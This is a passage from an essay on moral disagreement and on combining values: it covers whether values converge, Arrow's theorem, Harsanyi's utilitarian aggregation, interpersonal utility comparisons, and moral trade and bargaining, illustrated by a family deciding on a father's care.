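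Street's argument applies more to aliens than to humans. Creatures with a very different evolutionary history would probably not end up with our values, but humans share nearly all of their evolutionary history with one another. That may be why the seven kinds of cooperation appear in so many societies, and it gives some reason to expect partial convergence among humans. However, it also makes human agreement weaker evidence of moral truth, since people may agree because of their shared history rather than because they each discovered the truth independently.

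### Would present agreement last?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider whether most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. Some readers of their drafts thought this so likely that even a global dictator might do so under the right conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, partly because they think today's agreement is a poor guide to future agreement.

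People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist wants people to be healthy because illness is unpleasant, and a desire theorist because illness stops people from getting what they want. While disease is common, they can support the same hospitals. If technology removed disease and let people redesign their own minds, the hedonist might favour a state of unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, which the desire theorist would think nearly worthless. Their agreement was about instrumental value, and it would end when they no longer needed the same means.

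People also agree, or seem to, for reasons that have nothing to do with reflection. Under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against polygamy, which the Church had until then defended. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Outward conformity can become sincere belief, so when a survey finds agreement, we can't tell from it whether argument or pressure produced that agreement.

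Another reason for doubt is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. How close their views are now is therefore weak evidence of how close they would be after much more reflection. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. However, this comparison assumes that reflection doesn't lead people towards the same conclusions. If it does, they may eventually agree even if they reflect in different ways.

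Moral progress might suggest that there is such a destination. Many countries have abolished slavery, extended the vote and given women more rights, and most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democracies. Forethought points out that people with modern values will naturally approve of a trend towards modern values. There are also several explanations of the trend on which it need not continue:

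- It may be an accident of history. If the industrial revolution had begun in China, modern values might be less individualistic.
- Liberal values may have spread because they suit economies that depend on educated workers, and such economies may not last.
- Countries that trade with each other and want to avoid war have reasons to adopt similar values.

The growing gaps in the World Values Survey further weaken the case for optimism, because the liberal trend has been much stronger in the West than in Asia and Africa. Some past progress also happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued for their own rights, which chickens can't do and digital minds wouldn't do if someone designed them to enjoy servitude and never complain.

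### Could better advice bring people together?

Very capable AI advisers could remove many errors of fact and reasoning. Forethought suggests that each person might one day run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting what would feel like millions of years. If people disagree mainly because moral philosophy is too hard for human brains, this would do a great deal to help them agree.

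But people would still have to choose how to reflect, as Joan would if she had to decide between reading philosophy and working in a hospice. They may also differ over how much inconsistency to tolerate and how far they are willing to move from their present values. A subjectivist can't easily say that one method is correct for everybody. If each person's own attitudes decide the method, people who start with different attitudes have little reason to expect the same result.

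Even people who accepted the same moral theory might not agree on what to do. Two people who both wanted to maximize pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are most pleasant, including kinds nobody has ever had. According to Forethought, if there is no fact about which experiences are best, they are about as likely to choose the same ones as two people are to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

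This argument is persuasive only if nearly perfect agreement is necessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is, because they believe most of the future's possible value lies in a narrow range of outcomes. On easygoing views, a rough match would be enough. Joan and her brother don't need the same theory of pleasure to agree about their father's care. Most conflicts people face today require far less agreement than designing an ideal galaxy would.

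### Learning the truth without acting on it

Convergence seems more likely if moral realism is true, because there would be moral truths for everyone to discover. Forethought agrees, but expects most people to find those truths strange or even alien. If morality doesn't depend on what people want, it may well require things they don't want to do.

What happens next depends on how moral beliefs are connected to motivation. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe something is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If they are right, everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before, like people who accept that they should give more to charity but never do. Internalists think moral beliefs always motivate to some extent. If they are right, people who learned the truth would feel some motivation to act on it, which gives them a reason to avoid finding out. Joan might avoid asking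 the care home how her father is, because if she knew he was miserable she would feel she had to come back.

Many people may not want moral reflection to guide them. Someone choosing a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after thousands of years of thought, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Most people would buy the present anyway. They might also choose advisers who never raise such questions, as politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. An adviser who did raise them might be unable to explain the answer. Forethought compares this to trying to persuade a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

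Wealth might make people more willing to act on their moral beliefs. A person can use only so many houses, so even someone with a weak wish to do good might spend most of an enormous fortune on it. But some selfish wishes have no natural limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival. The evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. However, today's billionaires are a small and unusual group, and their fortunes are tiny compared with those MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind.

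Arguments could still persuade some people. Some already give away much of what they earn because an argument convinced them that they should. If there were enough of these people, and they could trade with people who wanted other things, a good outcome might not require everyone else to agree.

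## Can many people's values be combined into one ranking?

People who can't agree on what to do may still agree on a rule for turning their separate rankings into one. Philosophers and economists call this aggregation. A good rule would let a family or a country decide without first settling whose values are right.

Suppose Joan takes the post abroad. Her father could then live in a care home, stay in his own house with a live-in carer, or move in with her brother. The three of them rank the options as follows.

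| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | Care home | Carer | Brother's house |
| Her brother | Carer | Brother's house | Care home |
| Her father | Brother's house | Care home | Carer |

If they vote on two options at a time, the care home beats the carer, because Joan and her father prefer it. The carer beats the brother's house, because Joan and her brother prefer the carer. Yet the brother's house beats the care home, because her brother and father prefer the house. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is transitive. Whatever the family chooses, two of the three would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

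The family could vote in two rounds, first between two of the options and then between the winner and the third. But the option left out of the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides where Joan's father will live.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He didn't test rules one at a time, but listed conditions that a good rule should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five in their modern form:

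- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

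Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The family's rankings show why the conditions clash. Call some people "decisive" if the group ranking has to follow them whenever they all prefer one option to another. By weak Pareto, everyone together is decisive. Suppose Joan and her brother are decisive as a pair. Both prefer the carer to the brother's house, so the group ranking must put the carer above the house. That leaves the care home:

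- If the group ranks the carer above the care home, Joan's brother has got his way against both of the others.
- If it doesn't, the care home is at least as high as the carer and therefore above the brother's house, so Joan has got her way against both of the others.

Either way, one person has prevailed over the other two. By independence, that person must prevail whenever the three split the same way over those two options.

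This power extends to other pairs of options. Suppose Joan can get the care home ranked above her brother's house when the other two prefer the house. If all three prefer the house to the carer, the group must rank the care home above the house and the house above the carer. It must therefore rank the care home above the carer, even if only Joan has that preference. Repeating this step makes Joan a dictator. In a larger group, the same reasoning shrinks any decisive set of people until only one person is left.

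The political scientist William Riker went too far when he concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The theorem shows that no rule can meet the conditions for every possible set of rankings, but many actual sets cause no trouble. If Joan and her brother had the same ranking, for example, majority voting would produce that ranking. The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between two options. According to List's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two options that handles any set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie.

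May also applied Arrow's framework to conflicts within one person, with criteria in place of voters. If someone prefers whichever option is better on more criteria, their preferences can form a cycle, as the family's do. This might suggest that Joan has no acceptable way to combine her own values. The philosopher Susan Hurley replied that a moral value's ranking of the options is fixed, unlike a voter's, so Joan doesn't need a rule that would work for every possible set of rankings. Joan can also consider how much of each value is at stake, which rankings leave out.

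### Giving up a condition

One way to avoid Arrow's result is to ask for less than a full ranking. Sen showed that a rule can meet the other four conditions if the group's indifference need not be transitive. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that every such rule gives certain people a veto, so the group never prefers one option to another if any of them prefers the other. If everyone has a veto, the rule declares a tie between two options whenever two people disagree about them, so it doesn't help a divided family choose.

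Many voting methods give up independence instead. In a Borda count with four candidates, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. But if the first voter pretends to like B least, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the method in the eighteenth century, reportedly said that he intended it for honest people. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voters can sometimes benefit from lying under any rule that always picks a single winner from three or more options, unless the rule makes someone a dictator.

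Independence is also less obviously reasonable than it looks. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would have required that voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot, not affect how George W. Bush and Al Gore ranked against each other. But a voter who ranked Nader between Bush and Gore may well have cared more about which of them won than a voter who ranked him last. A Borda count would take this difference into account, but it wouldn't help Joan's family, because each option would get six points.

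The family would do better if their preferences had a simpler pattern. Suppose they only have to decide whether to spend $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000 a month on care. Joan wants to spend as much as possible and her father as little as possible. Her brother favours $2,000, and likes $3,000 better than $1,000. Each of them has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then always produces a ranking, and the middle voter's favourite comes first, so the family would spend $2,000.

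Discussion may help people reach single-peaked preferences even when they don't reach agreement, and Christian List and his colleagues found evidence in 2013 that it sometimes does. But such preferences arise most naturally when everyone judges the options by the same feature, such as cost, and people whose values conflict often don't. Joan may be thinking of her father's safety, her brother of their father's independence, and her father of the company he would have.

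### Using more than rankings

Rankings leave out facts that seem relevant. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and someone proposes moving money from Peter to Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. Their preferences would be the same if Peter were poor and Paul rich. A rule based only on people's preference rankings would therefore have to treat taking from the rich and taking from the poor alike.

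Voters could instead grade each option, for example as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible". Ranking the options by their median grades meets versions of all Arrow's conditions. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem didn't cover this possibility. But the method works only if people use the grades in roughly the same way. If Joan calls anything short of perfect "terrible" and her brother calls anything bearable "good", we learn no more from their grades than from their rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

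Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when a rule for combining people's values uses utilities, the numbers that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives by asking people about gambles. Each person's numbers are on a separate scale, so to escape the theorem the rule also needs some way of comparing one person with another. According to List, different comparisons make different rules possible.

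| What we can compare | Example | A rule this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Ann is worse off than Ben | Maximin: make the worst-off person as well off as possible |
| Differences | Ann would gain more than Ben would lose | Utilitarian: choose the highest total |
| Who is below zero | Ann is below the poverty line and Ben is above it | Head count: have as few people as possible below the line |
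| Levels, differences and distance from zero | Ann is twice as well off as Ben | Prioritarian: add up well-being, but give more weight to gains for people who have less |

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up utilities that starts from assumptions about risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them as follows:

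- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person meets the conditions of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall meets these conditions too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that the overall value of an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of its utilities for the n people involved:

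W(x) = a<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub>(x) + a<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub>(x) + … + a<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>(x),

where every weight is greater than zero.

To see why, suppose one outcome gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, and another gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. A coin toss between the two gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. By the third assumption, the toss is as good overall as an outcome that gives both of them 0.5 for certain. By the second, the toss's overall value is halfway between the values of the two unequal outcomes. The equal outcome's value must therefore also be halfway between them, so equality adds nothing to it. Only a weighted sum always has this property.

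People who think equality matters for its own sake will reject the argument at this point. In one coin toss, Ann and Ben both get 1 if the coin lands heads and both get 0 if it lands tails. In another, the coin decides which of them gets 1 and which gets 0. Each person's prospects are the same in both, so Harsanyi has to call the tosses equally good, although the second is certain to leave one person worse off than the other. The economist Peter Diamond made a related objection in 1967. If Ann and Ben have equal claims to something they can't share, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ann. But if both outcomes are equally good, the second assumption implies that the toss is no better than either outcome.

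Harsanyi's defenders can reply that people's utilities already reflect any harm that inequality or unfair treatment does to them. This reply doesn't answer someone who thinks an unequal outcome is worse even when it is no worse for anybody.

Harsanyi had another argument for the same formula. He thought an impartial person should judge a society as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. A rational person in that position would maximize their expected utility, so they would prefer the society with the highest average utility. John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to defend maximin. He thought people who didn't know who they would be should make the worst position as good as possible.

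### Is it utilitarianism?

Utilitarians want to maximize total well-being, but the utilities in Harsanyi's formula come from rankings of gambles. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that these utilities may not be the same quantity as well-being. Suppose a cautious attitude to risk is appropriate, so that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If Ann has a well-being of 100 and Ben has 0, their total well-being is 100 and their total utility is 10. If both have 36, their total well-being is 72 and their total utility is 12. Harsanyi's formula with equal weights would rank the equal outcome higher, but a utilitarian would prefer the unequal one.

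The two sides had trouble understanding each other. In 1976, Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker asks what numbers for welfare could mean if they don't come from gambles. The other answers that they reflect introspection. A year later, Harsanyi wrote that refusing to call the utilities in his formula a measure of welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the early utilitarians' use of "well-being" didn't settle which numerical scale they meant. Gambles provide one precise scale, so Harsanyi could adopt it and still be talking about well-being. On her view, the disagreement is only about what "well-being" means. This is persuasive if no other scale fits the word better. But a hedonist who thinks that pleasures have a felt intensity already has another scale in mind, and can sensibly ask whether the two match.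 Renaming the quantities also doesn't settle whether it is better for two people to have 36 each than for one to have 100 and the other 0.

Greaves accepts a separate objection, that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that everyone should have the same weight. Suppose option X gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, and option Y gives Ann 0 and Ben 0.6. The sum favours X by 1 to 0.6. But the unit of Ben's scale is arbitrary, so we could multiply his numbers by ten, and the sum would then favour Y by 6 to 1. Given its assumptions, the theorem implies that some weights are correct, but it doesn't determine which ones. Some bargaining rules work without comparing Ann's utilities with Ben's, but adding their utilities requires that comparison.

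The same problem arises for researchers who want an AI system to serve many people. One answer is to add up functions that record how much each person values every action in every situation, which *Policy Aggregation* (2024) calls "naïve." The paper also considers having each person rank the system's possible policies, but Arrow's theorem is a problem again if rankings are the only information used.

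### Comparing one person with another

People often compare how much different people would enjoy something. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of someone who can't use a concert ticket and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi thought such judgements were often mistaken but not meaningless. Economists and philosophers have suggested several ways to make them more precise.

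The simplest method is to score each person's best option 1 and their worst 0. This treats people alike in one sense, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, even in a choice like Joan's, which may matter far more to her than to her brother. The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose Ann prefers X to Y and Ben prefers Y to X. If those are the only options, each gets a 1 and a 0, so they tie. Now add an option Z, which Ann thinks is as bad as Y. Ben likes Z best, and his preference for Z over X is ten times as strong as his preference for Y over X. His score for Y falls to 0.1, so X now beats Y, although neither Ann nor Ben feels any differently about X or Y.

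List points out that expensive tastes and adaptive preferences are also a problem for comparing people by how well their preferences are satisfied. A person who is miserable without champagne would have a stronger claim on everyone else than the Calcutta widows would, because the widows had learned to expect little.

Harsanyi proposed instead that we imagine having another person's tastes and upbringing as well as their circumstances. He assumed that the same psychological laws determine how satisfied anyone would be, given their circumstances and personal characteristics. If we knew these laws, we could work out how satisfied Ann and Ben would be with each option. He admitted that we know very little about these laws and are especially likely to misjudge people from other cultures. He also doubted that someone unmoved by a kind of abstract art could ever tell whether its admirers really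 enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves.

Psychological laws might predict everything Ann and Ben will choose without showing whose satisfaction is greater. Harsanyi needs the laws to cover satisfaction itself, which we observe directly only in our own case.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons between people with the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice counts the same for everybody. This gives hedonists a common unit. But a person who can distinguish finer shades of feeling would count for more, and it isn't obvious that they should. The method also can't measure how much is at stake for someone who cares about knowledge or justice apart from the happiness these bring.

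Some philosophers compare what people have, such as income and liberties, or what they are able to do, instead of how satisfied they are. Rawls came to define the worst-off people by their share of "primary goods", which are useful whatever a person wants from life. These are much easier to observe than satisfaction. However, the same income does less for someone who needs a wheelchair, and anyone who compares what people are able to do has to decide which abilities matter most, which people with different values will disagree about.

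Rough comparisons of how much different people value something are often good enough. If one friend loves Mozart and another falls asleep at concerts, we don't need a theory of utility to know who should get the ticket. But a rule that adds up everyone's values on every question needs far more precise comparisons, and the more precise they are, the more they depend on disputed assumptions. Comparisons between humans and other species are even harder.

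### From the highest total to the greatest equality

Even with a common scale, people can disagree about the rule for combining values. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. In one case, the proposals would reduce the average cost of a medical visit by the following amounts.

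| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Total | Product | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 | 1 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | **203** | 10,201 | 1 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | **132,651** | **51** |

The utilitarian rule picks proposal two because it has the highest total. Maximin picks proposal three, as does the Nash product, a rule from bargaining theory that multiplies the amounts.

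These three rules belong to one family. Each chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ u<sub>i</sub><sup>1−α</sup> / (1 − α),

where u<sub>i</sub> is what group i gets and α measures how much the rule favours equality. When α is 0, this is just the total. As α approaches 1, the rule makes the same choices as the product, and as α grows without limit, it makes the same choices as maximin. At α = 0.5, the rule amounts to adding square roots, and proposal three already wins by about 21.4 to 21.1. The switch from proposal two comes at about 0.47.

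Moore and colleagues collected 216 answers to questions in which the proposal with the highest total differed from the one with the highest product. Of these answers, 116 (54%) matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the total. When participants also saw charts of the proposals, 67% to 76% of answers matched the product. Participants also preferred the proposal with the highest product to the one selected by maximin when the two differed. Earlier experiments had found that people prefer the highest total to maximin, so most people may want something between the two.

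This is some evidence that people don't just want the highest total, but it isn't strong evidence against utilitarianism. The word "compromise" may have led participants to look for an even split. Utilitarians also add up well-being, not dollars, so if saving $101 makes a group less than twice as well off as saving $51, proposal three might also produce the most well-being. The experiment also didn't address the hardest problem, because the groups' benefits came in the same units, such as dollars or years of life.

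The choice of rule matters in the same way when researchers combine values instead of benefits. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) combined value systems from the European Values Study using a method that can be adjusted from a utilitarian rule to an egalitarian one, and the results depended on the rule. For example, suppose three people think that liberty should have a weight of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in public decisions. The utilitarian rule minimizes their total distance from the result, so it chooses 0.2, which leaves the third person 0.7 away. The egalitarian rule minimizes the largest distance, so it chooses 0.5, which leaves nobody more than 0.4 away. The utilitarian rule gives the dissenter almost no influence, while the egalitarian rule gives a single extreme view as much influence as all the others combined.

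*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules using the values of 876 participants in a survey about a Dutch municipality's energy policy. Each person received a score for how closely the combined values matched their own, with 0 for a perfect match. The utilitarian rule produced the widest spread, including some very low scores. On one measure, the egalitarian rule kept everyone's score between about −12 and −8, but most people scored lower than they did when several groups each agreed on their own values.

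The researchers therefore recommend letting people form separate groups. When they set a moderate limit on how far people would move from their own values, the participants split into eight groups. One group's favourite policy, making the area a supplier of sustainable energy to the whole country, was another group's least favourite. The number of groups ranged from 45 under the strictest limit to one under the loosest. However, the researchers based these limits on the distances between people's values and did not ask anyone how far they would compromise.

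Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that combining values is a moral problem, not just an optimization problem. For example, a utilitarian and an egalitarian would choose different numbers for α, and to settle the matter by vote they would first have to agree on a voting rule. Forming separate groups avoids this disagreement only when each group can carry out its own decision. Two districts can adopt different energy policies, but Joan's father can live in only one place at a time.

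## Can conflicts of value be settled by trade and bargaining?

Joan's family could look for a deal instead of a rule. Joan cares most about her father's safety, her brother about their father's independence, and her father about company. Suppose her father stays in his own house with a carer, Joan pays for an alarm and a night nurse, and her brother comes to dinner three evenings a week. All three might prefer this to another month of argument, even though none of them has changed their mind about what matters most. Each only has to think the deal is better than what would happen without it, so they don't need to agree on how to rank their values.

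### Moral trade

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes two friends who make this kind of deal about ethics. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer on modern farms. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries. Without either persuading the other, they agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty for as long as Paul eats no meat. Paul gives up a small convenience, and in return several hundred dollars a year go to a cause he cares about. Victoria gives more than she would have for the sake of the poor alone, but she roughly doubles what she achieves for animals.

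Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Two charities that swap a car for a new website are not making a moral trade, because they trade only to meet different practical needs. In a pure moral trade, each side better achieves its moral aims, judged by its own standards. In a mixed one, at least one side gains in some other way, as when someone pays a stranger to stop eating meat.

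Even direct opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which both admire. The deal can work even if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, each sees the two gifts as equivalent to a single gift of $500 to their own side. They should then prefer the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

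A lottery can make some deals possible. Suppose two activists can each work alone on their own project, which each values at 10, or team up on one of the two projects. Each values teamwork on their own project at 18 and on the other's at 8. Neither will agree to join the other, since 8 is less than 10. But if they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect 13 on average. Ord points out that the activist whose project is chosen could instead compensate the other, for example by redirecting some of their own charitable donations.

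Trade of this kind most obviously suits consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, whoever brings them about. A vegetarian who thinks it wrong to harm animals may care more about not harming them herself than about other people's diets. Ord replies that she presumably also cares whether animals suffer, so she has some reason to make the trade. A follower of Aristotle might add that people become compassionate by acting compassionately, even if they start for other reasons. People with strict rules about promises may also make better trading partners than consequentialists, who may conclude that breaking a deal nobody can verify would do more good.

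Trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't eating meat when she isn't there. They can ask for receipts, set aside money that a cheater would forfeit, or end the deal if either suspects the other. It is harder to know what Paul would have done without the deal, and Paul himself may not know. If he was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria gains nothing from the deal. Moral trade could make this problem worse, because someone who expects an offer has a reason to put off doing the right thing until it comes.

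These difficulties may explain why there is so little organized moral trade. The best-known examples involve votes. In the 2000 American presidential election, websites helped Ralph Nader supporters who lived in closely contested states and preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush swap votes with Gore supporters in states where the result was certain. The swaps gave Gore votes where they could change the result, without reducing the national total Nader needed to qualify for public funding. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution, but a federal appeals court later ruled that the swaps were legal. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match donations intended for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before any trades took place, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on its founder's legal questions.

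A trade can be bad even if both parties approve of it. It may harm someone else, and if moral realism is true, both parties may be wrong about what they have gained.

### When a deal is better than a fight

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines two camps racing to build the first machine powerful enough to control the future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. Each camp has an even chance of winning. If each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, competing has an expected value of 50 for each camp.

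The camps could instead agree to eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They would keep some of every species, and perhaps add lifelike robots that don't suffer. If the ecologists think this is 60% as good as total victory, each side gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. These numbers come from each side's own attitude to gambles, so equal scores don't imply that the two sides care equally.

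To see where the extra value comes from, picture a graph with the welfarists' value along the bottom and the ecologists' up the side. A fight gives some point on the straight line between the two victories, depending on the odds. The best available compromises form a curve that bulges out above that line. Tomasik illustrates it with the formula

E = 100 − W<sup>2</sup>/100,

where W is the welfarists' value and E is the ecologists'. Raising W from 0 to 10 costs the ecologists only 1 point, because the welfarists can begin with the insects. Raising it from 90 to 100 costs them 19, because by then only the animals they love most are left. In the middle of the curve, both sides can have nearly 62.

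Compromise doesn't always offer both sides more than they could expect from fighting. If one side wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and each values every extra ton of metal equally, an equal split is worth exactly as much to each as an even chance of getting all the metal. An agent with increasing returns would rather gamble. If it thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size, half of all matter would give it only a quarter of the value it wants, while an even chance of getting all the matter is worth half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Most people are more like buyers of insurance, who will accept a little less on average to avoid losing everything.

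People often fight even though compromise is attractive, perhaps because both sides are too confident. If each camp thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 70, but on the curve, the ecologists get only 51 when the welfarists get 70. They will fight, although both could have had about 62. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so asking the other side for its estimate won't help much.

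### Dividing the gains

There are usually many deals that both sides prefer to fighting, and they will disagree about which to choose. In 1950, the American mathematician John Nash proposed a rule. First, find the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Then choose the deal with the highest value of

(u<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>1</sub>) × (u<sub>2</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>),

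where u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> are the parties' utilities from the deal and d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> are their utilities at the disagreement point. In other words, the rule multiplies the two gains.

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It never picks a deal if another would be better for one party and no worse for the other. It treats parties in identical positions alike. Removing deals it would not have chosen doesn't change its choice. It also gives the same answer whatever scale each party's utilities are on. If we double all the ecologists' numbers, every product doubles, so the same deal still has the largest product. Unlike a weighted sum, the rule therefore doesn't require anyone to compare one party's utility with the other's.

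When the camps are evenly matched, the disagreement point is 50 for each. A deal that gives the welfarists 55 leaves the ecologists 69.75, so the product of the gains is 5 × 19.75, or about 99. The product rises to 140 when the welfarists get 60 and falls to about 116 when they get 65. Its maximum is slightly above 140, at about 61 for the welfarists and 63 for the ecologists. The table shows what happens if the odds change while the possible deals stay the same.

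| Chance of winning a fight | Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Gains over fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% each | 61 | 63 | 11 and 13 |
| Welfarists 20%, ecologists 80% | 33 | 89 | 13 and 9 |
| Welfarists 80%, ecologists 20% | 85 | 28 | 5 and 8 |

Tomasik works through the second case in steps of two and gets about 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists. The shift in odds towards the ecologists leaves them 26 points better off and the welfarists 28 points worse off. The weaker side still gains from the bargain, and it gains more than the stronger side when each side's gain is measured on its own scale. But it starts so far behind that it ends up with much less of what it wants.

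Bargains therefore reflect power. Tomasik accepts this with the phrase "might makes right", though the model shows only that the powerful get their way, not that they are right. Joan's father is in a weak position, because if the family can't agree he will be left alone in a house that is no longer safe for him. He might accept almost anything, so his acceptance would be little evidence that the arrangement was fair. People who take no part in the bargaining, such as future generations, get only what a participant demands for them.

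### A parliament of moral views

A person who isn't sure which moral view is right could imagine a parliament where delegates for each view bargain with each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this in 2006, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea. Each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates trade votes and look for compromises before voting, and the person does what the parliament decides.

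In the voting system Newberry and Ord favour, delegates bargain believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer a small minority something, since the minority might win. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so that no widely hated option can succeed by luck. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

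In the main example, Kira is choosing her dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She divides her confidence between four views.

| View | Delegates | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of pigs matters too, but not that of clams | 30 | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10 | Lentil curry |
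| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or lentil curry |

If Kira followed the view she finds most likely, she would eat the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

It is doubtful that bargaining can settle conflicts of value. In a vote between the linguine and the curry, the linguine would win by 70 to 10, with 20 delegates indifferent. The ten who vote for the curry because they care about clams would have to win over some of the others, and they have nothing to offer when dinner is the only item on the agenda. They could get their way by giving up votes on questions that matter less to them, but that requires the parliament to consider many decisions together.

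Considering decisions one at a time can leave every view worse off than considering them together. Suppose Kira has three views that she finds equally likely, and three decisions to make. On each decision, a different view would gain 10 from a "yes" and the other two would each lose 1. If the parliament votes on the decisions separately, "no" wins by two to one every time, and every view ends up with 0. Three "yes" decisions would have given every view 8. Putting all of a person's decisions into one bargain would solve this problem, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord acknowledge this dilemma, and also that majorities in the parliament can form cycles, like those in Joan's family.

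The parliament does have an advantage over the main alternative, which is to multiply the stakes under each moral view by that view's likelihood and add up the results. That method needs a common scale for rival moral theories. It also lets a very unlikely view dominate if the stakes under it are enormous, such as a view on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. In the parliament, such a view gets delegates only in proportion to its likelihood. However, if delegates bargain as though a lottery would follow, a tiny party that wants something horrible enough can still win large concessions from the others, as in Cederborg's objection to random dictators.

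The proposal is also incomplete, and Newberry and Ord admit that specifying it fully might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. For now, it is more useful as a way to look for compromises than as a method that gives definite answers.

### Finding something to trade

London and Mohseni ask what happens when the parties, unlike those discussed so far, don't know what they want. In their example, the arborist and the baker could both get what they wanted once they saw there was more than one way to divide the orange. London and Mohseni call this step refinement. A person divides a roughly described option into more exact versions and values each separately.

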